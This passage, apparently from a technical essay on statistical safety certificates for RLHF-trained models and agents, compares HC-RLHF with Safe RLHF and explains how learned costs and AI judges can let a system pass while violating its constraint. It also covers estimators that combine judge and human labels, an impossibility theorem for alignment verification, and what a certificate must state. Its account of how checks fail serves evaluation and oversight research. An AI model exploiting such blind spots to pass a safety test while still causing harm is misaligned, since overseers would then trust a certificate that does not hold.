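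The experiment with LLaMA3.2-3B tested five thresholds from 0 to −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. A GPT-4 model also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and less harmful in 46 and more harmful in 29. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar. The better answers are a useful result, but they provide little evidence about the guarantee itself.

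The paper's guarantee covers the learned cost but not the difference between that cost and a human's judgment of harm. If the cost function underestimates the harm of the model's answers by 0.5 on average, the true average cost can exceed the certified limit by 0.5.

The threshold of zero is also hard to interpret, because a cost of zero need not separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. HC-RLHF drops these terms and uses only the Bradley–Terry model, which leaves the zero point undetermined (section 1).

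The certificate also covers only the average cost, which can be low even when a minority of answers are very harmful (section 1). Counting the answers above an agreed cost and applying the binomial limit to that count would avoid this problem.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) shows how a learned cost can misjudge safety. The cost function from Safe RLHF rated a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". Training on comparisons can also conflict with safety labels. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, and training on the comparisons can cause the least safe of several harmless answers to be rated unsafe. The paper's replacement, a classifier trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. The theorem behind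 the paper's method, like that of HC-RLHF, bounds only the average learned cost.

### The objection from proxy labels

Two ICLR 2026 workshop papers generalize this criticism. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* argues that labels from learned evaluators, or feedback inferred by a model, can introduce dependencies that the proofs behind such certificates assume are absent. A system may then appear certified while violating its constraint. *Towards Statistical Verification of Fairness in Agentic Alignment* makes the same argument about fairness guarantees. Both papers derive sufficient conditions for restoring the guarantees.

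All of the judge's labels share the mistakes of one model, so they are not the separate evidence that the binomial formula assumes. Suppose that 3% of an agent's answers are harmful in the same unusual way, and that there is a 10% chance that the judge, which was trained on a limited set of human labels, never learned to recognize this harm. If it didn't, it marks all of these answers as safe, and the agent passes a test for a 1% failure rate whether the judge labels 3,000 answers or a million. The probability of a false pass is therefore at least 10%, although the binomial formula gives a limit of 5%.

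A developer can fix this by checking the final agent with human labels that were not used to build the judge. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper on synthetic data and other stand-ins for real data, sets out the requirements for such an audit. The auditors must register the audit's design before they see its data. They must draw independent cases from the distribution that the claim covers, and use none of them to build the proxy, fit or calibrate the model, or choose thresholds or requirements.

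Human labels are expensive, so Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine a small human-labelled set with a large one labelled by a judge. The small set gives estimates of the judge's detection rate d, which is the share of bad answers that it flags, and its false-alarm rate f, which is the share of good answers that it flags. An agent with exactly the tolerated failure rate α should have a share of flagged answers equal to

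q = f + (d − f)α

To pass, the agent's share must be below q by a margin that covers the uncertainty in all the estimates. For 5% false passes the margin is

1.645 × √( q(1 − q)/N + α²d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/m₀ )

where N is the number of judge-labelled answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the human-labelled set.

How much this helps depends heavily on α. Suppose a judge has d = 90% and f = 5%, and the tolerated failure rate is 25%, one of the paper's settings. With 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge, an agent with a true failure rate of 15% passes about 94% of the time. A test using only the 100 human labels would allow up to 17 failures and pass the same agent 76% of the time.

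At α = 1%, the test works better without the judge. With ten bad and 990 good answers in the human-labelled set, and 100,000 answers labelled by the judge, q is 5.85% and the margin is 1.1 percentage points, so the agent passes only if the judge flags less than about 4.7% of its answers. But the judge wrongly flags 5% of good answers, so even an almost perfect agent usually fails. The 1,000 human labels alone would pass an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% more than 99% of the time.

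The margin is approximate and becomes unreliable when the human-labelled set contains few bad answers. If the judge happens to flag all of them, the formula treats the judge's detection rate as exactly 100%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two kinds of data but uses constrained maximum likelihood to estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. Both approaches require the human-labelled answers to be representative of the rest.

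### The objection that verification is impossible

A broader objection comes from Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, who proves that no verification procedure can have all three of these properties:

- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system;
- generality: it covers every possible input;
- tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

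The proof relies on three obstacles: checking a neural network on all inputs is computationally hard in the worst case, different internal goals can produce the same observed behaviour, and a finite number of observations cannot settle a claim about infinitely many inputs.

A method can have any two of the properties. Exact solvers are sound and general, but their running time can grow exponentially, which limits them to fairly small networks. Other methods are sound and fast but cover only part of the input space. Agarwal tested one of these on a tiny network whose output was meant to stay above 0.5 throughout a square region. The method certified up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive at 64% and above. The network classified only 95% of test points correctly, so its output may have been 0.5 or lower in some of the uncertified area.

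The two-environment test covers infinitely many environments with two questions and allows no false passes. This is consistent with the theorem because the test's assumptions remove the three obstacles. It assumes that the tester knows R and can read the agent's complete policy over a finite set of states, and that one reward function explains all the agent's behaviour.

Statistical certificates are not sound, because they allow a false pass with probability δ. They also guarantee less than Agarwal's definition of alignment requires, since a share α of cases may fail and inputs outside D are not covered. The theorem therefore doesn't rule them out, and Agarwal lists statistical assurance among the remaining options. Agarwal's concern is that developers measure systems against a proxy, and only experiments can bound how far the proxy is from what people actually want. The certificates therefore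 still depend on the human labels.

### What a certificate must state

Agarwal asks every safety claim to specify which of the three properties it gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers and what lies outside it. For a statistical certificate, someone outside the company can check the claim only if the certificate also gives:

- the exact version of the agent, and how it selects its answers;
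- the distribution D, including where the test cases came from and when;
- what counts as a failure, with the value of ε or η and the scale it refers to;
- α, δ and the pass rule, with proof that the developer fixed them before the test;
- the number of cases and the number of failures;
- who or what labelled the cases, how far the labels may be from the true reward, and the evidence for that figure;
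- which data went into training the agent, the learned reward and any judge;
- how many earlier versions took the same test, and what happened to them;
- the test's power at a stated failure rate below α;
- the changes that end the certificate's validity, such as further training or a new group of users.

An invented certificate might read: "Version 4 of the agent gave one answer to each of 3,000 questions drawn at random from those that users asked in June. Specialists with no time limit scored every answer, and 14 scored below 0.6. The pass rule, registered in May, allowed up to 20. With 95% confidence, these specialists would score at most 1% of the agent's answers to such questions below 0.6. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass this test 92% of the time. No earlier version took this test, and the result does not apply after any further training." A reader can recompute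 the limit from these figures. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives 0.73% for 14 failures in 3,000 cases, which is below the 1% in the certificate. The certificate does not cover R itself, because it gives no figure for how far the specialists' scores may be from R.
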